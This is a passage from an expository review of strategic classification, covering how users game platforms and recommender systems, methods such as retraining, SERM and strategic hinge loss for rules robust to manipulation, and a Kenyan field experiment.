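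The curse is therefore mainly a problem where data are scarce relative to the number of features, which is also where penalties are most useful. Eliaz and Spiegler (2022) extended the analysis to several features in *On incentive-compatible estimators* and again traced the incentive to misreport to selection and shrinkage. Few users could do these calculations, but they may not need to, because they can delete a cookie and see whether a website's suggestions improve. Firms could also sell advice on what to report, as they already sell advice on search rankings.

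### Reporting a dataset to a platform with other aims

Platforms and users often want different things. A shop may slant its recommendations towards its own products, and a user who suspects this may slant the data they provide in the other direction. The shop may then expect slanted data and correct for it. Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* whether the platform can still learn anything from the user.

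In their model the user holds a private dataset D and sends the platform a report M. The report costs nothing and the platform cannot check it. The platform then chooses a model with parameters w. Its preferred model for the true data is w*(D), while the user prefers w*(D) + b. Each side loses the squared distance between w and the model it prefers. Both know b, and both know the prior, which gives the probability of each possible w* before the platform receives a report. (The bias can equally well sit with the platform, because only the gap between the two preferred models matters.)

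In one example, a loan-scoring model assigns weights to income and credit score. Based on the data, each weight should be 1/3. A user who wants more generous scores prefers 13/30 for each, so b is 0.1 for each weight.

If the platform treated reports as accurate, this user would submit data that pointed to w* + b. If the platform expected this exaggeration and subtracted b, the user would exaggerate by 2b, and so on. Because of this escalation, the platform cannot rely on precise reports, though it can sometimes rely on vague ones.

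An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which the user sends its best report given how the platform interprets reports, and the platform chooses its best model given what each report implies about D. Aryal and colleagues call an equilibrium influential if the user sends at least two different reports with positive probability and the platform responds to them with different models. There is always an equilibrium without influence, in which the user sends the same report regardless of the data and the platform ignores it. The framework comes from the theory of cheap talk, which the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982.

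#### One parameter

Suppose w is a single number and w* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The user, who wants a higher w, sends "low" if w* is at most t and "high" otherwise. To minimise its expected loss, the platform sets w to the average value of w* given the report it receives, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high".

For these reports to be stable, a user whose w* is exactly t must be indifferent between them. That user wants t + b, which therefore has to lie halfway between the platform's two responses:

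t + b = ½ · [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = (1 + 2t)/4,

so t = ½ − 2b.

The cut-off t lies above 0 only if b < 1/4. When b is smaller than 1/4, users with w* below t prefer the platform's response to "low" and users with w* above t prefer its response to "high", because the benefit of a higher w grows with w*. When b is 1/4 or more, every user prefers the response to "high", even those with w* close to 0, so the platform learns nothing from the report. Allowing more detailed reports doesn't help in that case, because Aryal and colleagues proved that if any influential equilibrium exists, so does one with just two reports.

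With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the platform sets w to 0.15 or 0.65. A user with w* = 0.6 would like 0.7 but gets 0.65. Although neither side fully trusts the communication, both do better than if the platform ignored reports and always chose 0.5. The platform's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.031, and the user's falls from 0.093 to 0.041.

A smaller conflict allows finer reports. An equilibrium with n different reports exists if 2bn(n − 1) < 1, so there can be up to two reports at b = 0.1 and up to seven at b = 0.01. The user makes a report by submitting any dataset whose best model falls in the corresponding interval.

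#### Several parameters

With more than one parameter, influence can persist no matter how large the conflict is. Aryal and colleagues proved this for spherically symmetric priors, meaning that w* is equally likely to deviate from its mean in every direction. One example is a normal distribution with the same variance in all directions.

The proof uses a question on which the user and the platform have no conflict of interest. In the loan example, the user wants both weights to be higher by the same amount but doesn't want to change the difference between them. The user can therefore be trusted to report whether income deserves more weight, compared with credit score, than the platform expected.

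More generally, let w̄ be the mean of the prior and v a direction at right angles to b. Cut the prior in half through w̄ and have the user report whether v · (w* − w̄) is positive or negative. Because of the symmetry, the platform responds with w̄ + αv or w̄ − αv for some positive α. The user wants whichever is closer to w* + b, and so prefers the first when

v · (w* − w̄ + b) ≥ 0.

Since v · b = 0, the user prefers the response to the true report however large the bias b is. The prior must be symmetric so that the two responses differ only along v. With an asymmetric prior, a report about v could also change the platform's estimate in the direction of b, which would give the user a reason to lie. For arbitrary priors, finding the user's best equilibrium is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

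Aryal and colleagues also ran simulations on records of credit approvals, school admissions, online loans and a census, using a linear model and a small neural network. In all eight combinations of dataset and model, users who reported strategically had a higher average payoff than under a baseline platform that ignored reports, but in seven of them the results varied by more than the average gain. When the researchers added noise to how the platform read the reports, users did worse than the baseline on the census data.

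The larger problem is that both sides must know b and the prior. Shoppers rarely know how much a shop's recommendations favour its own products. A platform that knew b and the prior could also use the same algorithms to undo its users' adjustments.

### Training a recommender by withholding clicks

People who use recommender systems have no dataset to submit. Their data are their clicks, skips and likes, which they produce while using the service, and each one affects what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model this as a repeated game. The platform first commits to an algorithm p and to a set of user models, each a hypothesis about how this person behaves. The user then chooses a strategy q, knowing both. In each round:

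1. The platform makes a recommendation Z, drawn according to p and its current belief μ about which user model is right.
2. The user responds with a behaviour B, such as a click, according to q.
3. The user receives a payoff U(Z, B) and the platform receives V(Z, B).
4. The platform updates μ by Bayes' rule.

A naive user picks whatever behaviour has the highest immediate payoff, and so behaves in the same way under every algorithm. A strategic user looks ahead to the belief that the platform will eventually settle on and chooses the q that maximises

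min over μ of Ū(p(μ), q).

Here μ ranges over the beliefs the platform might end up with if the user follows q. Ū is the user's average payoff, minus a cost for departing from naive behaviour. Because these users care only about their long-run payoff, a platform can't discourage them by delaying its use of new data.

#### Better recommendations, worse data

Cen and colleagues illustrate the model with a film service that gains 1 from every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film they like and loses 1 by clicking on one they dislike. The service sorts its catalogue into horror and comedy and allows for only three kinds of user: those who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on both.

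Suppose the service offers ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes six of the horror films and five of the comedies. If the user clicks on everything they like, their clicks suggest that they watch both, and the service recommends an even mixture, of which they like 55%. If they ignore every comedy, the service recommends horror, of which they like 60%. (These figures leave out a small share of recommendations that the service makes at random.) Ignoring comedies therefore gets the user more recommendations they like and the service more clicks.

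The platform gains here because its user models are too crude to describe this user, who compensates for that. In general, Cen and colleagues proved that strategic users never leave the platform worse off than naive ones if the platform and its users have identical payoffs. The same holds if the payoffs differ only as they do in the film example, where the platform benefits from every click but the user likes some and regrets others. Both results assume that the platform keeps its algorithm and its set of user models fixed.

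The user's click records can mislead the platform when it considers a change. Suppose it considers a filter that almost eliminates toxic films, which happen to be the six horror films the user likes and the five comedies the user doesn't. The user has never clicked on a comedy, and the filter would make comedies a slightly larger share of the random recommendations, so the service predicts a small drop in clicks. But the user would switch to clicking only on comedies. The service would then recommend mostly the five remaining comedies, all of which the user likes, and the click rate would rise from 60% to nearly 100%.

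Cen and colleagues proved that, for any way of dividing a catalogue into two groups of at least four items, there are cases where the platform correctly predicts its payoff under the current algorithm but expects a loss from a new one that would have raised it. Even user models that can describe almost any behaviour give badly wrong predictions for some user preferences and alternative algorithms, including algorithms as similar to the current one as desired. Adding a user model can also lower the platform's payoff by removing the pretence that had been getting the user good recommendations. These results show what can happen for some preferences and algorithms, but not how often it does.

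If a platform turns to signals that users don't think about, such as how long they pause on a post, users who find out will start to manage those too. Cen and colleagues propose removing the motive for strategic behaviour instead. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it gives the user no reason to depart from naive behaviour and guarantees an average payoff of at least κ. Their suggestions include letting users choose between several algorithms and giving them a direct way to provide feedback.

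#### A test with a music player

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people really behave like this. The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people online, of whom 657 remained after exclusions for technical faults, failed attention checks and extreme values. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose the songs at random, so any differences in behaviour between groups came from what the researchers had told them.

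Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers also divided everyone at random into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third no information. The table shows average differences in the number of actions per participant in the second session.

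| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| told that likes count more, against no information | +2.9 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| told that listening time counts more, against no information | −3.0 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| expecting recommendations, against not expecting them | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

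Participants who heard that likes counted more used the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time counted more. Those who expected recommendations also spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. Responses did not differ consistently between participants above and below 35, although the researchers had expected young people to respond more strongly. Expecting recommendations had a larger effect on people who often used music services, adding 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for the rest.

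Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That could explain why people clicked "like" more often after hearing that likes mattered. It explains less well why the group told about listening time used the buttons less, since its instructions did not mention them. It does not explain why people who expected recommendations clicked more on controls that nobody had said the algorithm was tracking.

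One result fits the theory less well. If people were planning ahead, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it, but Cen and colleagues found no sign of this. They suggest participants already believed that likes were the best way to influence a music service. Alternatively, people who expected something at the end may have paid closer attention throughout. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone's efforts would have improved their recommendations.

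Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use in daily life or "hide" things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were ambiguous. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

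The answers still show what people do. Some browse privately or keep several accounts so that a friend's link won't affect their recommendations. Others skip songs they enjoy for fear of hearing nothing else. One participant, who explained that "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm," marked a song they hated as "liked" because they wanted more punk.

This behaviour complicates the tests that platforms use to compare algorithms. A new algorithm may produce more likes because users prefer its recommendations or because they are working harder to correct them.

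### Taking one's data elsewhere

Users who can't change their data at a reasonable cost may still be able to choose who gets them. Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, study people who choose between several services, such as digital lenders, and decide how much to use each one. Their features and labels are fixed. They want a positive decision, as in the standard model, but pursue it by going where they can get it. If A_j is how much a user uses service j, and u_j is the benefit per unit of use, which is positive only if the service accepts them, the user maximises

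Σ A_j u_j − (1/q)(Σ A_j)^q, with q > 1.

The second term is a cost that rises ever faster with total use. The user therefore chooses the service that offers the greatest benefit, uses it more if the benefit is larger, and stays away if no service accepts them. Each service has data only on its own customers and retrains on that data.

When there are several services, repeatedly refitting models on the latest data may never settle, although it eventually settled at a threshold of 0.6 in the worked example with a single lender. Suppose applicants have two features, each good or bad, and only those with two good features will repay. Lender A checks only the first feature and lender B only the second. Applicants with only the first feature good borrow from A, and those with only the second good borrow from B.

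When A retrains, all its customers are good on the first feature, and only the second separates those who repay from those who default, so A switches to checking the second feature alone. B switches to the first for the same reason. The lenders have now swapped rules, so the unqualified applicants swap lenders, and the cycle repeats forever.

Remembering past customers breaks the cycle. In Shekhtman and Dean's version, the weight that a service gives to each user when it retrains in round t is

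M_t = (A_t + p · M_{t−1})/(1 + p),

where A_t is the user's current use of the service and p sets the strength of memory. With p = 0 the service considers only its current customers. With any p above 0, lender A still remembers the defaulters it attracted when it checked the first feature. Once it has also seen those who got in on the second, it learns to require both.

Shekhtman and Dean proved that services with memory always reach zero loss in a finite number of rounds, because a service never repeats a mistake about someone it remembers and the number of users is finite. At zero loss, every service classifies all its own customers correctly, and unqualified users have left. They also simulated five banks that had to detect forged banknotes. The system settled after four rounds with memory, while without it the forgeries were still moving back and forth between two banks after ten rounds.

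The proof assumes that some rule classifies everyone perfectly and that a service keeps its current rule unless new data give it a reason to change. Real records rarely allow perfect classification. For a second simulation, on fraudulent bank account applications, Shekhtman and Dean had to remove the cases that a linear model got wrong. If mistakes were unavoidable, a small weight on data from past customers might not be enough to stop the cycle. Zero loss also doesn't account for qualified people whom every service would wrongly reject. They never apply, so no service collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

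## Training a model to anticipate manipulation

When users have learned to game a rule, the usual response is to collect new data and fit the model again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied when this works. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the features and labels that the platform observes once users have responded to θ. Each round of retraining chooses

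θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

To do this, the platform takes the latest records as given and finds the model that would have performed best on them. It doesn't need a theory of how its users behave.

A model is stable if refitting it on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is evaluated after users respond to it. In strategic classification, the optimal model is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Retraining looks for a stable model, which may not be optimal.

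Repeated retraining may not find a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with no flat stretches) and the data shift only a little when the parameters change. Without those conditions, it can cycle between models. In their simplest example, a platform predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

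With a strongly convex loss, stable and optimal models also lie close together, and the largest possible gap between them shrinks as users respond less. So retraining is a reasonable policy where people respond weakly. The lender in the worked example lost only one percentage point of accuracy by retraining its way to a threshold of 0.6 instead of publishing 0.7. (Accuracy itself is neither smooth nor convex, so the guarantees apply to the losses that platforms use in its place, such as logistic loss with a penalty.)

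### Why a committed rule relies less on gameable data

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out which way retraining goes wrong. Suppose a college sets the size of each student's scholarship from a test score x. A student has a level of preparation η, which is also the score they would get without coaching, and a gaming ability γ, which depends on things like access to tutors. The college sees only x and awards

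Y = βx + β₀.

It wants the award to match η and loses (Y − η)². The weight β is the reward for an extra point, so students put more into coaching when β is higher. If raising the score by d costs d²/(2mγ), a student's best response is to raise it by mβγ, where m measures how easy the test is to game. The score is then

x = η + mβγ.

A high score may therefore come from good preparation or good tutors, and a larger β makes it harder to tell which.

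The college's loss has two parts. First, even the best prediction of η from x will be off, because the score mixes preparation with coaching. Second, the college loses more if it weights the score differently than the best prediction does. In Frankel and Kartik's example, m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. If students respond to a weight of β, the weight that best predicts η is 1/(1 + β²).

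A college that starts from ungamed scores will give them a weight of 1. Students respond by getting coached, and when the college refits, the best-fitting weight is 0.5. Students then cut back on coaching, so scores become more informative and the next weight is 0.8. The next two weights are 0.61 and 0.73, and the process eventually settles at 0.68.

| Rule | Weight on the score | Loss because scores are uninformative | Loss from misusing them | Total loss |
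|---|---|---|---|---|
| same award for everyone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| fitted to ungamed scores | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| stable under retraining | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| committed in advance | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

At a weight of 0.68, the college makes the best possible use of the scores it receives. The loss from misusing the scores is at its minimum there, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. It also makes the scores more informative, and this gain outweighs the harm, so the college does better with a lower weight. The best one is 0.59. Frankel and Kartik proved that the committed weight is below any positive stable weight, whatever the variances and the correlation.

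The committed rule is hard to stick to. When students respond to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.74, so anyone who refits the model will conclude that the college is wasting information. A college in a competitive market may not be able to choose this rule. If students prepare for a test that hundreds of colleges use, one college can't reduce coaching by ignoring part of the score. It would only make worse awards than its rivals.

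In this model, a penalty could make retraining stop at the right place. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adds one to each refit for this purpose. In the scholarship example, adding 0.35β² to the college's loss at every refit would bring the weight down to 0.59. But the college has to know how students respond to work out the 0.35, and the main attraction of retraining was that the college didn't need to know this.

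The result depends on students differing in gaming ability, γ, and on the college wanting to match η. If all students had the same γ, every score would rise by the same amount and the college could subtract it, much as the lender in the worked example recovered its full accuracy by raising the threshold. If the college values whatever makes a student good at raising scores, such as diligence, then coaching reveals something useful. In the example, once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to reward, the committed weight is higher than the stable one. A college that wants students to study for the test for its own sake would also raise the weight.

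When a platform can use several features, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on the ones that are easiest to change. A credit score, for example, would rely more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their limit they are using this month.

### Strategy-robust learning

Frankel and Kartik assume that the college knows how students respond and the makeup of the student population. Hardt and colleagues asked what a platform can do if it knows users' costs but must learn everything else from a sample of labelled examples.

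Let OPT be the highest value of Pr(h(x') = y) that any rule h could achieve. This is the accuracy, after gaming, of a platform that already knew every label. A training method is strategy-robust for a class of cost functions if, for every population, every true labelling and every cost function in the class, it can use enough examples to return a rule with

Pr(h(x') = y) ≥ OPT − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The platform chooses ε and δ, and smaller values require more examples. OPT already allows for gaming, so a strategy-robust rule may still be much less accurate than an ordinary model would be if nobody gamed it.

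#### An algorithm for separable costs

Hardt and colleagues found a strategy-robust method for costs of the form

c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}.

These costs are called separable. Here c₁(x) is the value of the features a user starts with, and c₂(x') is the cost of the features they end up with. If the feature is the number of books in the home, c₁(x) is the price of the books the user already has and c₂(x') is the price of all the books they end up with.

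Suppose acceptance is worth 1. A user gets in if the cheapest position that the rule accepts costs less than 1 more than their starting point. Nothing else about the rule matters, so two rules with the same cheapest accepted position admit the same people. The platform can therefore ignore every rule except thresholds on c₂, and training becomes a search for one number:

1. Compute c₁(x) for each labelled example.
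2. For each example, list the highest threshold that this person could afford to reach. Add a threshold that nobody can reach.
3. For each threshold s on the list, assume that everyone with c₁(x) ≥ s − 1 will get in, and count the mistakes.
4. Publish the rule "accept if c₂(x) ≥ s", using the s with the fewest mistakes.

For the lender in the worked example, c₁ and c₂ are both 5 times the score. With enough data, the count of mistakes is lowest when s − 1 is 2.5, so the lender publishes s = 3.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.7.

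When there are several features and the cost of changing them is linear, with coefficient αⱼ per unit of feature j, this method's published rule weights each feature by αⱼ. The labels determine only the threshold. As a result, a feature that predicts repayment very well but is easy to change gets little weight, while one that is hard to change gets a lot of weight even if it predicts nothing.

This follows from the questionable assumption that a reduction in one feature offsets the cost of raising another. Real applicants can't usually give up a degree in exchange for a higher income. But a linear cost depends only on the total change, so a user who lowers a feature that costs 1 per unit by one unit can raise a feature that costs 0.1 per unit by ten units at no net cost. If the platform's weights differ at all from these unit costs, every user can be accepted at no net cost.

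The algorithm runs quickly, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on the number of features. By my calculation from the paper's formula, the formal guarantee still requires about 400,000 examples to be 95% sure of coming within ten percentage points of OPT, though worst-case bounds like this one tend to be very loose.

#### Why general costs are hard

For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even if the platform knows everyone's label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. In their construction, each move costs either a little less than acceptance is worth or a little more. Accepting one position lets in everyone who can move there for less than acceptance is worth, and each of those people may be able to reach other positions too. Whether to accept one position therefore depends on which others are accepted, and Hardt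 and colleagues showed that solving this problem would also solve a standard hard problem in logic.

In an intermediate case, users have k different ways to game the rule, each with its own separable cost, and pick the cheapest. A version of the algorithm handles this by searching for k thresholds at once. Its running time grows roughly as the number of examples to the power k, so it is practical only for small k. The hardness result covers only the worst cases and a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows, so it does not rule out methods that usually do well.

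#### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The users here are spammers, and the result they want is to pass as legitimate. The researchers kept 15 of the 60 features and gave each one a price based on what a spammer would lose by changing it. Removing a web address or phone number cost 1 per unit because it defeats the purpose of the message. Gaining followers also cost 1. Adding words or capital letters cost 0.1. (They standardised the features first, so a unit is one standard deviation.)

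They admitted that these prices were rather arbitrary, so they built errors into the test. The algorithm trained on prices with random noise added, while the simulated spammers faced a different cost that included the squared distance moved. It still beat a linear support vector machine that ignored gaming, even when spammers gamed only a little. A hybrid that mixed the prices with the support vector machine's weights often did better than either.

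### Putting the response inside the loss

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, proposed a method that does not need separable costs. They call it strategic empirical risk minimisation, or SERM, and *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) describes this way of adapting the loss as the most common approach in the literature. SERM minimises the average loss on the features that users would move to:

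minimise over f: Σ L(Δ_f(xᵢ), yᵢ, f) + λR(f).

Here f is the scoring function, L is the loss, and Δ_f(xᵢ) is user i's best response to the rule based on f. The last term is a penalty, either an ordinary one or one that protects users, as a later section explains. The function f appears twice inside the loss because it determines both how users change their features and how the platform classifies them afterward.

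Modern training works by gradient descent. It computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it. For SERM, that change has two parts:

total effect of a weight = effect on the score of x' + effect on where x' is.

Retraining by gradient descent uses only the first part, because it treats the moved features as fixed data. The second part lets SERM aim for the optimal rule instead of a stable one.

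The second part is also difficult to compute. A user's benefit jumps as soon as they cross the threshold, so a tiny change in the rule can make someone who was staying put suddenly move all the way to the boundary. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the jump with a smooth curve,

σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1),

where z is the user's score. The curve rises from −1 to 1, and more steeply for smaller τ. They chose this curve because it is the difference of two bowl-shaped functions. A solver can replace the first of them with a straight line that touches it at the current guess, which leaves a problem with a single peak. It finds the peak, draws a new line there and repeats, usually no more than five times. Existing software then computes how the solution would shift if the weights changed.

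The whole procedure takes as input labelled records from before anyone gamed the rule, a cost function, a type of model, and a value of τ. It runs as follows:

1. Start with some initial weights.
2. Take a batch of records and solve the smoothed problem for each user, to find where they would move under the current weights.
3. Score the moved features and compare the results with the labels.
4. Compute both parts of each weight's effect on the loss, and adjust the weights.
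5. Repeat with new batches until accuracy on a separate set of records, also after simulated moves, stops improving.

Training produces an ordinary scoring rule that the platform can publish. Most of Levanon and Rosenfeld's runs needed no more than seven passes through the data. The score must be linear in whatever users can change. A later section covers models that don't meet this requirement.

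They repeated the spam experiment with a cost that combined the linear prices with squared distance. An ordinary model classified 81% of the reviews correctly when nobody gamed it and about 54% when spammers did, compared with 50% for guessing. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, which assumed purely linear costs, got about 69% when the squared part was close to zero, but its accuracy quickly fell to 50% as that part grew. SERM got about 80% once the squared part made up a fifth or more of the cost.

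The earlier algorithm tolerated error much less well in this test than its inventors reported. But the comparison favours SERM, which was trained on exactly the cost function that the simulated spammers used. It shows how much accuracy a platform can recover if it knows users' costs, and how badly it can do if it assumes the wrong kind of cost. On three further datasets, covering credit, card fraud and firms in financial distress, SERM again came close to the accuracy of an ordinary model that nobody games.

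Smoothing with a large τ keeps the computation stable, but it makes the simulated users behave less like people facing a real threshold. Levanon and Rosenfeld trained with τ = 1 and tested with τ = 0.2, so even the test users followed a smoothed version of the best response.

### The strategic hinge loss

For linear rules, a platform can avoid simulating each user's move. As an earlier section described, the ordinary hinge loss works poorly on moved features. Everyone who moves stops at the decision boundary, so the loss is the same for a user who barely had to move and one who could only just reach it.

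Suppose the rule accepts anyone with w · x + b ≥ 0, the cost of a move is proportional to its length, and r is the longest move worth making. The quickest way to raise the score is to go straight towards the boundary, and a move of length r in that direction adds r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. So a user gets in exactly when

w · x + b + r‖w‖ ≥ 0.

This condition involves only the original features. With labels of 1 for qualified users and −1 for the rest, the strategic hinge loss of Levanon and Rosenfeld's later paper is

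max{0, 1 − y(w · x + b + r‖w‖)}.

In the worked example, r is 0.2. Suppose the lender publishes the threshold of 0.7 as 10x − 7 ≥ 0. Applicants who start at 0.52 and 0.68 both move to 0.7, where their score is zero, so the ordinary hinge loss is 1 for each of them whether or not they would repay. The strategic version uses shifted scores of 0.2 and 1.8. If both would default, their losses are 1.2 and 2.8. The second loss is larger because the threshold would have to rise further to exclude that applicant. If both would repay, their losses are 0.8 and 0.

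Levanon and Rosenfeld proved a bound on the strategic hinge's error on new data that is almost the same as the standard bound for the ordinary hinge loss. In simulations on easy synthetic data, both losses reached roughly the best possible accuracy with the full training set, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples. On harder data, the ordinary hinge loss applied to moved features never reached the best accuracy, even on its training examples. However, the strategic hinge's added term makes the loss non-convex for qualified users, so training can get stuck at a rule that is better than similar rules but not the best overall.

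The loss has become a common choice, according to *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026). Researchers have also adapted the shift to other measures of the effort needed to change features. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) uses it for people who change only the feature that raises their score most for a given effort. The shift is then the most they can raise their score by changing that feature with the effort they are willing to make.

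### A loss that counts openness to manipulation

All the methods so far are designed to make accurate decisions after users have manipulated their features. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that the standard loss is zero even when a qualified user has to manipulate to be accepted.

Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, wrote a different priority into the loss. They represent users' options as a manipulation graph, with an arrow from x to x' if the move costs no more than acceptance is worth. Their strategic manipulation loss is 1 if either of these is true, and 0 otherwise:

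- h(x) ≠ y, so the rule is wrong about the user's original features;
- h(x) = 0, but there is an arrow from x to some x' with h(x') = 1.

To avoid a loss, then, the rule has to accept qualified users as they are and leave unqualified users no affordable way in.

Lechner and Urner give an example with users at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Those at 3 and 4 are qualified, and everyone can move up by one position. A platform that wants accuracy accepts only position 4. Every decision is then correct, because users at 3 move up and get in, while users at 2 can't reach 4. But every user at 3 has to move up despite being qualified, so under the manipulation loss, this rule's loss is the share of users at 3. If the platform accepts positions 3 and 4 instead, no qualified user has to move, but users at 2 get in by moving to 3, so the loss is the share of users at 2. If 10% of users are at 2 and 30% are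 at 3, a platform minimizing this loss chooses the second rule, even though its accuracy is only 90%.

For the lender in the worked example, this loss leads to a threshold of 0.6. Wherever the lender puts the threshold, the fifth of applicants just below it can manipulate, and each of them counts as a loss. The lender does best to place that group between 0.4 and 0.6, where it would have made the most mistakes anyway. Accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.74, and applicants who start between 0.6 and 0.7 no longer pay anything. (Retraining also ended at 0.6, but only because applicants in the example are spread evenly.)

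The platform could forbid any rule that gives users a reason to manipulate, but Lechner and Urner show why this may be too strict. If there is a user at every whole number and each can move one step up or down, the only rules that give nobody a reason to manipulate are to accept everyone and to reject everyone. Counting manipulation as a loss instead lets the platform weigh it against errors.

The basic loss handles that trade-off crudely, however. It counts a qualified user who could get in for a trivial sum the same as one who would have to spend nearly the whole value of the loan, or who has no way in at all. It also does not let the designer specify how much worse a wrong decision is than an unnecessary payment. A platform that cares about the size of those payments would need a penalty based on users' costs.

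### What the platform has to know in advance

The methods differ in what they require before training can start, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

| Method | What the platform must know about users | Data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| retraining | nothing | latest records, after users have moved | proofs, and simulated responses on real credit data |
| committed linear rule | how strongly they respond, and how much this varies | summary figures for ungamed features and gaming ability | proofs |
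| algorithm for separable costs | the cost function | labelled records from before gaming | proofs, and simulated spammers |
| SERM | the cost function and the form of the response | labelled records from before gaming | simulated responses on four real datasets |
| strategic hinge loss | how far they can afford to move | labelled records from before gaming | proofs, and simulated responses |
| strategic manipulation loss | which moves are worth making, but not their exact cost | labelled records from before gaming | proofs |

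Training a model to anticipate manipulation requires records of people's original features, but a platform that has used a published rule for years has records of people who were already responding to it. If it treats these as original features, training will count the same responses twice. Suppose the lender in the worked example has been using the correct threshold of 0.7. Everyone who started between 0.5 and 0.7 is then recorded at exactly 0.7. If the lender treats those scores as original and assumes that applicants can add 0.2, any threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 looks equally accurate, because the records contain nobody between 0.5 and 0.7. If it picks 0.9, it will turn away everyone who started below 0.7, and its accuracy will fall to 0.71.

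The researchers did not observe anyone changing their features in any of the experiments described here. They computed every response from a formula, although the datasets were real except for the synthetic ones used for the hinge loss. Hardt and colleagues at least gave their simulated spammers different costs from the ones the algorithm assumed. To learn whether people respond as the formula predicts, a platform has to publish a rule and see what they do, as researchers did in Kenya.

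## A field test of strategy-robust rules in Kenya

In 2019 and early 2020, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid people in Nairobi according to how they used their phones, and told some of them exactly how the payments worked. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the researchers say they believe this was the first time anyone had trained a strategy-robust rule and then tested it on people who could game it. They began designing the experiment in 2017 and released an early account, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, in 2020.

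The researchers modelled the field test on digital credit, in which an app lends small sums to people whose phone use suggests that they will repay. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers had learned to game the apps. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rule, then took $30,000 from the lender in a day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans themselves, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain trait, such as a high income.

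### The rule and the predicted response

The platform predicts a trait y from a list of features x, such as the number of calls a person makes in a week, and pays the person

π(x) = α + β′x,

where β holds a weight for each feature and β′x is the weighted sum. Each person has a natural level of each feature, n, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it. With a single feature, moving from n to x costs (c/2)(x − n)², so a person chooses the x that maximises

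α + βx − (c/2)(x − n)².

One more unit of x always earns β. At a distance d from the natural level, one more unit costs cd. The person therefore keeps going until cd = β, which gives

x = n + β/c.

With several features, the costs form a matrix C and the best response is x = n + C⁻¹β. If changing one feature doesn't make any other feature easier or harder to change, feature k moves by βₖ/cₖ.

People also differ in gaming ability, γ. Someone with twice the average ability shifts each feature twice as far. The shift in feature k is γβₖ/cₖ, which raises that person's payment by γβₖ²/cₖ, so halving the weight βₖ cuts this increase to a quarter.

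An ordinary rule minimises the average of (y − α − β′n)², as if everyone would stay at n. The robust rule minimises the average of

(y − α − β′(n + C⁻¹β))².

Because γ varies in ways the platform cannot observe, the robust rule puts less weight on the features that are easiest to change, just as the college in Frankel and Kartik's model puts less weight on test scores.

### The weekly challenges

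The researchers recruited adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. 1,557 people installed an app that recorded when they called and texted, which apps they used, where they went and their battery level. The researchers computed more than 1,000 features from these records. Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, and participants received their earnings by mobile money a week later.

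In the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured how difficult it was for participants to manipulate their behaviour. In some weeks participants got a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In others the app paid them for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assigned the behaviour and the rate at random. A few rates were negative, so participants lost money for each call or text.

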